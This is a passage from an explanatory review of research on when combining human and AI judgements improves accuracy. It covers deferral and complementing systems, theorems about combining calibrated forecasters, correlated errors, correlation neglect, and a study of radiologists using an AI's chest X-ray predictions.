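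With the 97.1% accurate base model from CIFAR-10H, a person whose true accuracy is 98% should fail the entry condition but would pass it about 23% of the time. Someone whose true accuracy is 96% should pass but would fail about 31% of the time.

Researchers could use the same labels to test the joint system directly, by running it on the validation images and comparing how many mistakes it corrects with how many right answers it turns into wrong ones. For the 98% person, at the CIFAR-10H rates, corrections would outnumber new mistakes on almost nine in ten validation sets of 200 images. This test is also noisy, but it measures the gain without assuming that it depends on which partner is more accurate.

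### Why a near-perfect expert can lose accuracy

Pitawela and colleagues cite only one loss as evidence for their condition, a fall in a Chaoyang expert's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.3%. On 2,059 test patches, the expert's labels contained about 8 errors before the system revised them and about 14 afterwards. If the system corrected all 8 errors, it must have introduced about 14 new ones. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the system harmed this expert.

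Even if the loss were real, explaining it would not require the general law that the paper proposes. The expert's error rate was 0.4%, so the system could raise accuracy by at most 0.4 points. It could also get wrong any of the 99.6% of labels that the expert got right, so it had to leave almost all of those unchanged to avoid a loss. Turning at most about 0.7% of the right answers into wrong ones would be enough to produce the reported result. With a person who is right 90% of the time, the same rate would lower accuracy by 0.6 points, and correcting one in ten of that person's mistakes would more than make up for it.

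Learning when to overrule such an expert is also difficult. With two equally likely classes and symmetric errors, an answer from an expert who is right 99.6% of the time carries odds of 249 to 1. The system should overrule that answer only when the model's independent evidence is stronger. If the model assigns 99.9% confidence to answers that are right only 99% of the time, the system would overrule the expert too often, and detecting a calibration error this small takes many labelled cases. An ideal combination could still use the model's evidence, as the earlier derivation showed, but a trained system may not learn to do so accurately enough.

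The entry condition may therefore be reasonable as a precaution. It needs only two accuracy scores, and it can prevent a system that experts do not control from overturning their correct answers. An expert with 99.6% accuracy would make fewer than one error on average in 200 validation images, so even testing the joint system directly could provide little evidence of whether it helps. If overturning a correct cancer diagnosis does more harm than leaving a mistake uncorrected, there is a good case for letting such an expert work alone.

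Pitawela and colleagues' rule applies this precaution regardless of the base model's accuracy, but the benefit lost depends on that accuracy. If the base model is 97% accurate, most of the people the rule excludes have few errors left to correct. If it is only 60% accurate, the rule also excludes people who are right 70% of the time and could benefit much more.

### Agreeing with people or correcting them

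L2CU can change a person's label without their consent. But when the person makes the final decision, a model can correct their mistakes only if they are willing to follow it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* examines a conflict between earning the person's trust and correcting them.

The paper assumes that people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the model with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the confident cases. A model that often contradicts their confident answers therefore has less influence when they are unsure.

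Suppose a person is confident on half of all cases and unsure on the rest. They are right on 80% of the confident cases and 50% of the unsure ones, so their overall accuracy is 65%. One model agrees with them on 45% of the confident cases and is right on 75% of the unsure ones, which raises the team's accuracy to 70.6%. Another agrees with them on 90% of the confident cases but is right on only 45% of the unsure ones, which lowers the team's accuracy to 62.8%. A model that agreed on 90% of the confident cases and was right on 75% of the unsure ones would raise it to 76.3%.

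The paper proves that a single model cannot generally achieve the best possible result on both measures. Its theorem applies to models trained with logistic loss and gives a minimum for how much performance on unsure cases worsens for each small improvement in agreement on confident ones:

cost ≥ (λ_r / κ) · (d_c / d_a) · (−cos φ)

Here d_a and d_c are the distances from the current model's parameters to those of the best agreeing model and the best correcting model. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses increase fastest, and the minimum is positive only when improving one goal harms the other. The factor λ_r depends on how sharply the two losses curve, and κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when confident. As the model approaches the best agreeing model, d_a approaches zero and the cost grows without limit, provided the two goals still conflict.

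The researchers tested the idea on WoofNette, a set of photographs showing five everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the people's decisions using error rates and confidence from a pilot study. The simulated people were 65.1% accurate alone:

| Model | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
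| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| The last two models, with the more confident one giving advice | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained for agreement and the one trained for correction had almost the same accuracy, and both were less accurate than the people they advised. Yet one lowered team accuracy by more than four points, while the other raised it by almost five. Comparing only the person's accuracy with the model's would not distinguish the two models.

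Resolving the conflict over trust explains only part of the gain from using both models. Without the human, the two models together were almost 13 points more accurate than the model trained for its own accuracy, partly because the researchers stopped training each model early. The theorem also concerns models with limited flexibility. A larger model that could recognise when people are likely to feel confident might learn to behave like the two models combined. Even then, the team would keep every mistake a person makes confidently, because the paper assumes that confident people never change their answer.

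## What can be promised when the relation between the errors is unknown or strong?

Learning-to-complement systems learn when to trust each partner from cases with both a person's label and a reference answer. The Bayesian models need similar records or an assumption such as independence. A hospital that has just bought a model may have no such records and no basis for the assumption. It may know how accurate the model and its pathologists are separately, but not which patches they both get wrong. Some guarantees still hold then, but they are much weaker than the gains derived earlier.

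### Calibration alone does not protect the person

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) examined what a system can guarantee when both partners are known only to be calibrated. Each partner gives a probability for one of two classes, and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into an answer. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate partner on every possible collection of cases. They prove that a rule can meet even this weak standard only if it always follows the same partner, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

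Suppose a pathologist and a model each give a probability of cancer for 17 patches, and the system follows whichever of them is more confident:

| Patches | True class | Pathologist's probability of cancer | Model's probability of cancer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cancer | 60% | 20% | Benign |
| 2 | Benign | 60% | 0% | Benign |
| 12 | Benign | 0% | 20% | Benign |

Both partners are calibrated. The pathologist gives five patches a 60% chance of being cancer, and three of them are. The model gives fifteen patches a 20% chance, and three of them are cancers. Alone, she would be right on 15 patches and the model on 14. The system is right on only 14, because it follows the model on the three cancers.

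If we add 17 more patches with the partners' roles swapped, each partner is right on 29 of the 34 patches and the system on 28, so the system is less accurate than either partner. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers, so it is also less accurate than either partner.

A rule that answered "cancer" whenever one partner gave 60% and the other 20% would get all 34 patches right, but it would fail on other sets of patches. In one such set, the pathologist gives 60% and the model 20% for four benign patches, 60% and 100% for six cancers, and 100% and 20% for one cancer. Both partners are still calibrated, but the rule gets all four benign patches wrong.

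The general proof uses the same construction. If a rule does not always follow the same partner, each partner has a pair of probabilities at which the rule contradicts them. Around each such pair, Peng and colleagues build a collection on which the rule is less accurate than the partner it contradicts and no more accurate than the other. Mixing these collections produces one on which the rule is less accurate than both partners.

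A single collection is enough to show that a gain over the human cannot be promised. Any rule that sometimes overrules an unsure person in favour of an unsure model can make that person's labels worse. L2CU's entry condition would not prevent this. If the swapped patches are twice as common as the original ones, the pathologist is right on 43 of 51 patches and the more accurate model on 44, but the system is right on only 42.

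The exception for certainty lets a system follow the pathologist by default and switch to a calibrated model's answer only when the model is certain, without any risk of lowering her accuracy. If the model gives 100% for cancer, every such patch is cancerous, whatever she thinks. Switching raises her accuracy if she was wrong on any of those patches, regardless of the model's overall accuracy. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis and offside calls in football. A confidence of 95% would not be safe, because the patches on which she disagrees with the model could all be among the 5% it gets wrong. Checking that a real model's 100% can be trusted takes labelled data.

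The theorem applies to rules that do not randomise, judged by accuracy on two-class tasks. Under squared error, averaging the two partners' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate partner. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) considers two forecasters, one of whom has strictly more information, and nobody knows which one. A suitable rule has a squared error at most about 0.0225 higher than always following the better-informed forecaster.

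### Counting reports without knowing the answers

The rules in Peng and colleagues' theorem use only one pair of probabilities at a time. A system could also count how often each pair occurs, which requires no true labels. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows that such counts sometimes reveal what a pair means.

In their example, cases fall into three equally common groups. One expert predicts a 30% chance for each case in groups 1 and 2 and 70% for each case in group 3. Another predicts 10% for group 1 and 60% for groups 2 and 3. Both experts are calibrated, so the actual rate is 10% in group 1 and averages 30% across groups 1 and 2, which means it must be 50% in group 2. A new forecaster can then predict 10%, 50% and 70% for the three groups, which is more informative than either expert's forecast.

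The same arithmetic solves the 17-patch example. The five patches that the pathologist rates at 60% must contain three cancers. The model rates two of those five at 0%, so the other three must all be cancers.

Calibration usually supplies too few equations to work out every combination of the partners' forecasts. If each partner can give only two different probabilities, there are four combinations but only three independent equations. The method also depends on exact calibration, which real partners rarely have. Tang and Zhang's algorithm for finding the best possible improvement is fast only if the new forecaster may randomise. If each kind of case must always receive the same forecast, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

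### When the disputed condition is right

A hospital might know that its partners are calibrated and also have a full confusion matrix for each one from separate studies, so that only the relation between their errors is unknown. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, looked for the decision rule with the best worst-case result in this situation.

In their example, a health agency must decide whether to give patients a Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, and treating a flu patient is worth −20. In one study, 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients had a cough. Another study measured how often each group has a fever, but there is no data on both symptoms together. Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient on average. The best rule based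 on fever alone is worth 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

This holds for any choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world. A decision rule can be described by the share of Covid patients it treats and the share of flu patients it treats. In the worst case, a rule that uses both symptoms can achieve only the pairs of shares that cough alone or fever alone could achieve, and mixtures of those pairs. The payoff is a weighted sum of the two shares, so no mixture can be better than the best of the single-symptom pairs it combines.

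Pitawela and colleagues' condition is correct when nobody knows how the partners' errors are related. In that case, a system for a two-class task can guarantee a gain over the human only if the model is more accurate than the human, whatever the model's confidence. In the earlier example of an 80% pathologist and a 70% model with informative confidence, the gain disappeared when both partners found the same patches easy. Without knowing whether they do, the hospital can be sure of only 80%, by ignoring the model. L2CU is in a different position because it trains on people's labels together with images and consensus answers.

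With more than two actions, both sources can contribute to the guarantee. If the agency also has a flu treatment with mirror-image payoffs, it can use cough to decide on the Covid treatment and fever to decide on the flu treatment. This guarantees 17, whereas using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 15. De Oliveira and colleagues extend this idea to larger problems by basing each part of the decision on the source that is best for it.

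### An adviser of uncertain quality

Byun and Wilder study a person who has some idea of how the partners' errors are related, but is unsure how good the AI is. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to predict hundreds of experimental results and compare its predictions with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right.

In the main model, the truth is a number, such as the size of an effect, and both partners predict it with normally distributed errors. The scientist knows how accurate she is and how her predictions vary with the AI's. She does not know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth, so she considers a range of possibilities and wants a rule that helps in all of them.

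Two quantities determine whether one exists. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the largest possible covariance between the two partners' errors. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let u be the share of the variation in the truth that her own predictions leave unexplained, and V the variance of the AI's predictions. Adding a suitable positive multiple of the AI's prediction to her own is guaranteed to help if and only if

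γ < δ · u

and the guaranteed reduction in her mean squared error is then

(δ · u − γ)² / V

If γ is zero or negative, any positive δ is enough, so she needs to believe only that the AI is at least slightly informative. The errors do not move together in this case, and the AI's contribution shifts her prediction towards the truth on average. If the errors do move together, the AI tends to overshoot when she does, and following it can make her prediction less accurate.

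Suppose the truth and the AI's predictions both have a variance of 1, she explains 60% of the variation, and δ is 0.5. Her error alone is then 0.40, and the guarantee depends on γ as follows:

| Largest possible error covariance γ | Guaranteed error with the AI |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 or more | No guaranteed gain |

A better scientist has a smaller u, so she can tolerate less shared error. If she knew the AI's quality exactly, she could benefit from any new information in its predictions, which matches the earlier derivation for a single human. Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrides the person's decision only when even the most cautious estimate of the AI's quality supports it.

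They then measured how the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini correlated with people's errors on two sets of human predictions. ForecastBench contains forecasts of real events, and a collection from the TESS project contains predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried to use prompts to make the models' errors less like people's. In some prompts, they told the model to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the obvious view, or to reason differently from its own first attempt. In others, used only on ForecastBench, they gave the model people's written reasons and asked it to depart from them, or they restricted the information it could use.

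Arguing against the obvious view changed the correlation most. The last two columns give mean squared errors, after a rescaling that makes the best use of the human predictions:

| Predictions | Prompt | Error correlation | Human alone | Human and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench | Contrarian | 0.50 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| TESS | Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
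| TESS | Contrarian | −0.34 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Only one of the ten combinations of prompt and data set in Byun and Wilder's results produced a negative correlation. On ForecastBench, telling the model to correct human errors raised the correlation to 0.995. They conclude that prompting is unreliable and that developers should train models to supply what people lack.

The TESS results also bear on the disputed condition. With the ordinary prompt, the model's own error was 0.0285, far above the human error of 0.0104 before rescaling, yet using the model reduced human error by about 3%. The contrarian prompt raised the model's error to 0.0351 but more than doubled the reduction in human error, to about 6%.

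The ForecastBench figure of 0.96 is harder to interpret. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always answer close to 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if their small departures from 50% are unrelated. The human error before rescaling was also 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that would result from always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions. The TESS figures are better evidence of how much the partners' mistakes overlap.

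### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Peng and colleagues name joint data as a way to avoid their theorem's conclusion, and Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) show how to use it in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a given class can distinguish, then test whether a person can distinguish them.

They call a group S indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in the class,

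|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the algorithm's input, Y the true outcome and α a small tolerance. Within such a group, no algorithm's output has more than a weak relation to the truth. If the person's predictions do vary with the truth there, they contain something the algorithms miss. The person may have extra information, or may use the same information in a way that no algorithm in the class can.

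The method sorts all cases into such groups and, in each group, fits a simple regression of the outcome on the person's prediction. The regression's squared error in the group is lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between the person's prediction and the outcome, minus 2α.

Suppose the algorithms cannot tell apart 100 patches, half of which are cancers. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. A pathologist who labels 80% of each kind correctly has a covariance of 0.15 with the truth, so her labels should reduce the error by 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, to 0.16. A direct calculation gives the same result. If her labels were unrelated to the truth among these patches, the regression would give them no weight.

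Alur and colleagues applied this to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients (29.6%), some of whom did not have atelectasis. The radiologists identified between 19% and 48% of these false positives.

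The radiologists' labels would hardly have improved accuracy, though. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse, so the algorithms were right on 106. The radiologists were right on 107, 97 and 107, because they also missed some real cases. Their judgement was still informative. When the first radiologist reported no collapse, the chance of one fell from 72% to about 49%, which could matter for a decision about treatment even though the two answers were then almost equally likely.

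In a second test, the task was to predict from photographs which groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. The researchers trained a predictor that no small decision tree could substantially improve on. It was 72.2% accurate, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human judges. Yet among photographs to which it gave similar probabilities, people's predictions correlated with the outcome, so they could add information the predictor had missed.

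These results concern gain over the algorithm. The same records can be used to test for gain over the human by reversing the roles. For example, the test can check whether the model's output still varies with the truth among the patches that a pathologist labels "adenoma" with medium confidence. If it does, the output contains information about the truth that her label and confidence rating do not, regardless of which partner is more accurate overall.

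Two partners with different information can also exchange predictions over a few rounds until they agree. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that the final prediction combines what both know if their information meets certain conditions. The proof requires no assumption about how the cases arise.

### What a single label leaves out

Obstacles remain even with joint data, because a system usually receives much less from the person than the person knows. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even an ideal combination can lose the person's calibration while keeping the model's.

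Suppose a pathologist is 95% sure of an adenoma on clear patches and 55% sure on blurred ones, while the model's probabilities are the same for both kinds. She writes "adenoma" on one patch of each kind. The system receives identical inputs for the two patches, so it returns the same joint probability, which is too low for the clear patch and too high for the blurred one. That probability can still be exactly right on average over all such patches, and the system then looks well calibrated when cases are sorted by the model's output.

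In a simulation, the joint probabilities matched the true frequencies within each of the model's groups. Within the human's groups, they were off by an average of 9 percentage points when the partners' information overlapped and 14 when it was independent. The larger error means that the combination loses more of the person's knowledge when the information is independent. It does not mean that independent information is harmful, since such information also gives the combination more to gain. Collecting several separate judgements from the same person would recover some of the lost knowledge, and training the model to be calibrated within the person's groups would also help.

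A different weakness of deferral is that the system must identify the cases where the person is better before it receives the person's answer. Suppose a pathologist is right on 95% of patches when the patient's history is informative and 55% when it is not, and the two situations are equally common. The model is 80% accurate in both. If the system has no access to the history, it has only her 75% average to go on, so it never defers and stays at 80%. With access, it would defer to her when the history is informative and reach 87.5%. A system that combined her answer and confidence with the model's prediction could also reach 87.5%, because her confidence would show when the history had helped.

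### A claimed ceiling for strongly correlated partners

Guo and colleagues claim that when the correlation between two partners' errors exceeds a threshold, ρ*, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner. This limit would apply even with perfect knowledge of both partners. For two equally accurate partners, they put ρ* at roughly the accuracy itself, divided by √(K − 1) when there are K classes.

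For the same pair, the error correlation is a smaller number than the latent correlation ρ. Converting one into the other allows a direct test. The earlier factor for two equal partners, √(2/(1 + ρ)), gives these results for two partners at 80%, whose threshold would be about 0.8:

| Latent correlation | Correlation between errors | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 84.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.46 | 81.9% |
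| 0.90 | 0.69 | 80.6% |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 80.1% |

The gain shrinks steadily as the latent correlation rises, but it stays positive at the supposed threshold and at every other correlation below 1. The theorem is meant to cover the rule that achieves this gain. In Guo and colleagues' model, a system can recover each partner's underlying score exactly from that partner's confidence, then add the two scores. The factor √(2/(1 + ρ)) is the same for any number of classes, so adding classes cannot create a threshold either.

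The proof is right that the chance of picking the right partner in a disagreement falls towards one half as the error correlation approaches 1. The mistake is to assume that this chance reaches the break-even point at some correlation below 1. For equal partners the break-even point is one half, so the chance reaches it only in the limit. At an error correlation of 0.8, following the more confident partner is still right in about 54% of disagreements.

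Other parts of the paper raise similar doubts. The full formula for ρ* reduces to the partners' accuracy only when that accuracy is close to chance. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formula for team accuracy gives 75% for two independent partners who are both guessing in a two-class task, where no rule for combining their answers can do better than 50%.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless report that predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.94 on ImageNet-16H and 0.91 on CIFAR-10H. These correlations are weak evidence for the threshold, because team accuracy depends heavily on the members' accuracy, and many formulas would capture that dependence. In a more relevant comparison of 4,000 pairs, the 2,153 below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3 (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8). That interval is compatible with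 no gain, but also with the small gains that the correlated-score formula predicts for strongly correlated partners.

The threshold has some value as a practical warning. At an error correlation of 0.8, two partners who are each 80% accurate disagree on only 6.4% of cases, and the best rule gains a quarter of a percentage point. A gain that small would need more than 20,000 labelled cases to be two standard errors above zero.

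## What changes when the person makes the final decision?

In almost all human–AI teams that researchers have tested, the person sees the model's output and then decides. An ideal rule for combining two answers cannot lose accuracy by using the model's output, but a person can, because she may not notice how much of the model's evidence she already has. If that share is large enough, the AI helps only if it is at least as accurate as she is. A version of Pitawela and colleagues' condition can therefore hold when people take advice, although it does not hold for ideal computed combinations.

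### What the AI adds and what misuse costs

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* splits the effect of AI assistance into two parts:

loss of the person alone − loss of the person with the AI = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misuse

The value of the new information is how much an ideal Bayesian with the person's evidence could reduce the loss by also seeing the AI's output. The penalty measures how far the person's answers are from the ideal ones. The equation is exact for losses such as squared error and log loss. For these losses, the best answer is the average of the possible truths given the evidence, and the expected extra loss from any other answer depends only on how it differs from the best one.

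The value can never be negative, so if assistance makes people less accurate, the cause must be the way they use it.

The value of an AI's advice also depends on what the person already knows, so the AI's accuracy is a poor guide to it. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, a flag from either one alone does not justify it, but flags from both do. An AI that summarises evidence the physician has already used adds nothing, however accurate it is.

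### A pool of shared cues

To describe this redundancy, the paper assumes that the truth is a number, such as the size of a tumour, and that each cue in a large pool equals the truth plus an independent random error. The person and the AI each average the cues they have, and some cues may belong to both.

The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The person's precision τ_H and the AI's precision τ_A are proportional to the number of cues each has. The precision of what was known beforehand is τ_0. The overlap coefficient is

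λ = cues that both have / cues that the AI has

If an AI uses ten features of a scan and a radiologist has noticed four of them, λ is 0.4.

An ideal Bayesian who sees the AI's output gains evidence with precision

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

and her expected squared error falls from 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) to 1/(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_new). This is the perfect-square gain derived earlier for a person and a model with correlated scores, written in different symbols. The latent correlation ρ corresponds to λ·√(τ_A/τ_H). An AI of any accuracy therefore helps an ideal Bayesian unless λ is 1, though it helps less as overlap rises.

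If both partners have a precision of 1 and λ is 0.5, the AI's new cues have a precision of 0.5, but τ_new is only 0.33 because the person sees a single average and cannot fully separate the new cues from those she already had.

The paper treats overlap as mainly a property of the subject area. If a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the person already has stays roughly constant. That share would change if the AI gained a new kind of data, or if people began to look at different things.

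There is a limit on λ, however, because the partners cannot share more cues than the person has:

λ ≤ τ_H/τ_A

An AI that is twice as precise as the person can have an overlap of at most 0.5. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI has all of her cues, so she has nothing to add to its answer.

### Counting the shared cues twice

A person with correlation neglect treats the AI's output as independent of her own evidence. She weights the prior estimate, her own estimate H and the AI's estimate A by their precisions:

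answer = (τ_0·μ_0 + τ_H·H + τ_A·A) / T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here μ_0 is the prior estimate. If the three errors really were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/T. But the shared cues give the person's and the AI's errors a covariance of λ/τ_H. This adds 2·τ_H·τ_A·(λ/τ_H)/T², so her loss is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Setting this below her loss alone, 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and simplifying shows that the AI helps her if

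τ_A > (2λ − 1)·(τ_0 + τ_H)

If λ is below 0.5, the right-hand side is negative, so any informative AI helps. If λ is above 0.5, a weak AI makes her less accurate.

The AI's loss alone is 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). The same kind of comparison shows that the AI does better alone than the person does with its help if

2λτ_A·(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H·(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A)

Take τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.67. The AI helps once its precision exceeds 0.34 × 2 = 0.68. The second condition becomes 1.34τ_A² + 0.34τ_A − 2 > 0, which holds above about 1.10. Between these two values, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Her own loss is 0.500, and the other losses depend on the AI:

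| AI precision | AI alone | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Person with AI | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.511 | Person alone |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.488 | Person with AI |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.482 | Person with AI |
| 1.3 | 0.435 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.463 | AI alone |

The AI with a precision of 0.9 is weaker than the person but still improves her estimates, even though she counts two thirds of its evidence twice. A weaker AI can do only a little harm in this example, raising her squared error by about 2% at worst. Even an AI with no new evidence could raise it by at most 12.5%.

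At λ = 0.75 the band closes because both thresholds equal 1, the person's own precision. The AI must match her precision before it helps at all, and any better AI would do better alone. The disputed condition holds here only because she misuses the evidence. An AI with a precision of 0.9 would still reduce an ideal Bayesian's loss from 0.50 to 0.47.

With more overlap, the requirement becomes stricter than the disputed condition. At λ = 0.8, the AI needs a precision of 1.2 to help. Above about λ = 0.81, the AI would need more precision than the limit on λ allows, so no AI could help this person.

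### Yes-or-no decisions

The 0.75 in this example depends on the prior information. In general, the AI must match the person once λ reaches

1/2 + τ_H / (2·(τ_0 + τ_H))

This value is close to 1 when the prior contains little information compared with the person's own evidence. Someone who counts evidence twice gives the prior too little weight, but this error matters less when the prior is weak.

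Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up by the same research group, apply the idea to a choice between two equally likely answers. They also allow for trust, β, which multiplies the weight the person gives the AI's evidence. For a person who neglects correlation completely, the AI helps if

τ_A > τ_H · (β + 2λ − 2) / β

With full trust (β = 1), this is the earlier threshold with τ_0 set to zero. In this two-class model, τ is the square of the signal strength used earlier, so the thresholds are easy to work out for the pathologist who is right 85.6% of the time:

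| Overlap λ | The AI helps her if its accuracy is above | The AI does better alone if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.75 | 77.3% | 87.9% |
| 0.9 | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 85.6% |

An AI that is 83% accurate helps the person slightly even if she already has 90% of its evidence and counts that 90% twice. The AI has to match her accuracy only if it has no new evidence.

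Trusting the AI too little can protect the person from harm. If she gives it half the weight she should, it can harm her only when the overlap exceeds 0.75, instead of 0.5. But she also gains less from a strong AI. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone does better than she does with its help once its accuracy reaches 89.6%, instead of 91.1%. Persuading people to trust an AI more is therefore useful when its evidence is mostly new to them, but can backfire when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they know.

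### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how professionals depart from the ideal. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

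The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these medical conditions have no definitive test. To see how the same radiologist used the AI on the same patient, they had 33 radiologists read 60 patients' cases in all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Another 35 radiologists read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The other 159 never read the same case twice.

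CheXpert agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Given one patient with a finding and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's did not.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did help, bringing their answers 4% closer to the specialists'.

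The AI's predictions brought no average gain, but they helped in some cases and hurt in others. They helped when the AI was nearly sure that a finding was absent, and reduced accuracy when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was there. An ideal Bayesian would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

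To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

log odds with the AI = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log odds without the AI)

For an ideal Bayesian radiologist, b and d are both 1, and only the AI evidence that is new to the radiologist counts. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent of their own. The version of the model that best matched their answers assumed that they treated the AI's evidence as independent. Two versions that allowed for shared evidence fitted much worse.

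A radiologist who weighs her own evidence correctly cannot get worse just by giving the AI too little weight. She moves in the right direction but not far enough, so an ideal Bayesian would also change any decision she changes. She can move in the wrong direction, however, if she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and for one patient the radiologist gives it a probability of 40% and the AI gives a probability of 30%. If she has already used most of what the AI saw in the image, the AI's lower figure could well be a reason to lower hers. But if she treats the AI as an independent source, she takes its 30% as new evidence for the finding, because it is far above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, she would raise her probability from 40% to about 50%.

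Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the assessments by how neglect would affect them. The average distance from the specialists' verdict was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of the AI on a radiologist who neglects shared evidence | Share of assessments | Observed change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

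Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost cancel out, which explains why the radiologists gained nothing on average.

The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should read it, counting a radiologist's time as $10 per patient. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, but mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence ideally, working with the AI would be best for most cases once a missed diagnosis cost several thousand dollars. The results therefore support assigning each case to either the AI or a radiologist, as in learning to defer, unless training or a better interface can correct radiologists'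 mistakes in combining the evidence.

The AI was more accurate than most of these radiologists, but this was not enough to produce a gain. The orthopaedists in the spinal X-ray study, however, gained from an AI slightly less accurate than they were. When people take advice, an AI more accurate than the person is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain.

The radiologists saw 50 example predictions before the experiment but received no feedback on their answers during it. Longer experience might teach them to recognize when the AI repeats what they have already noticed. CheXpert dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the results apply to generative AI, which can explain its answers.

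### Do people follow a distorted version of Bayes' rule?

The radiologists' equation may describe their mistakes but not how people reason. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate, from photographs, the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of probabilities.

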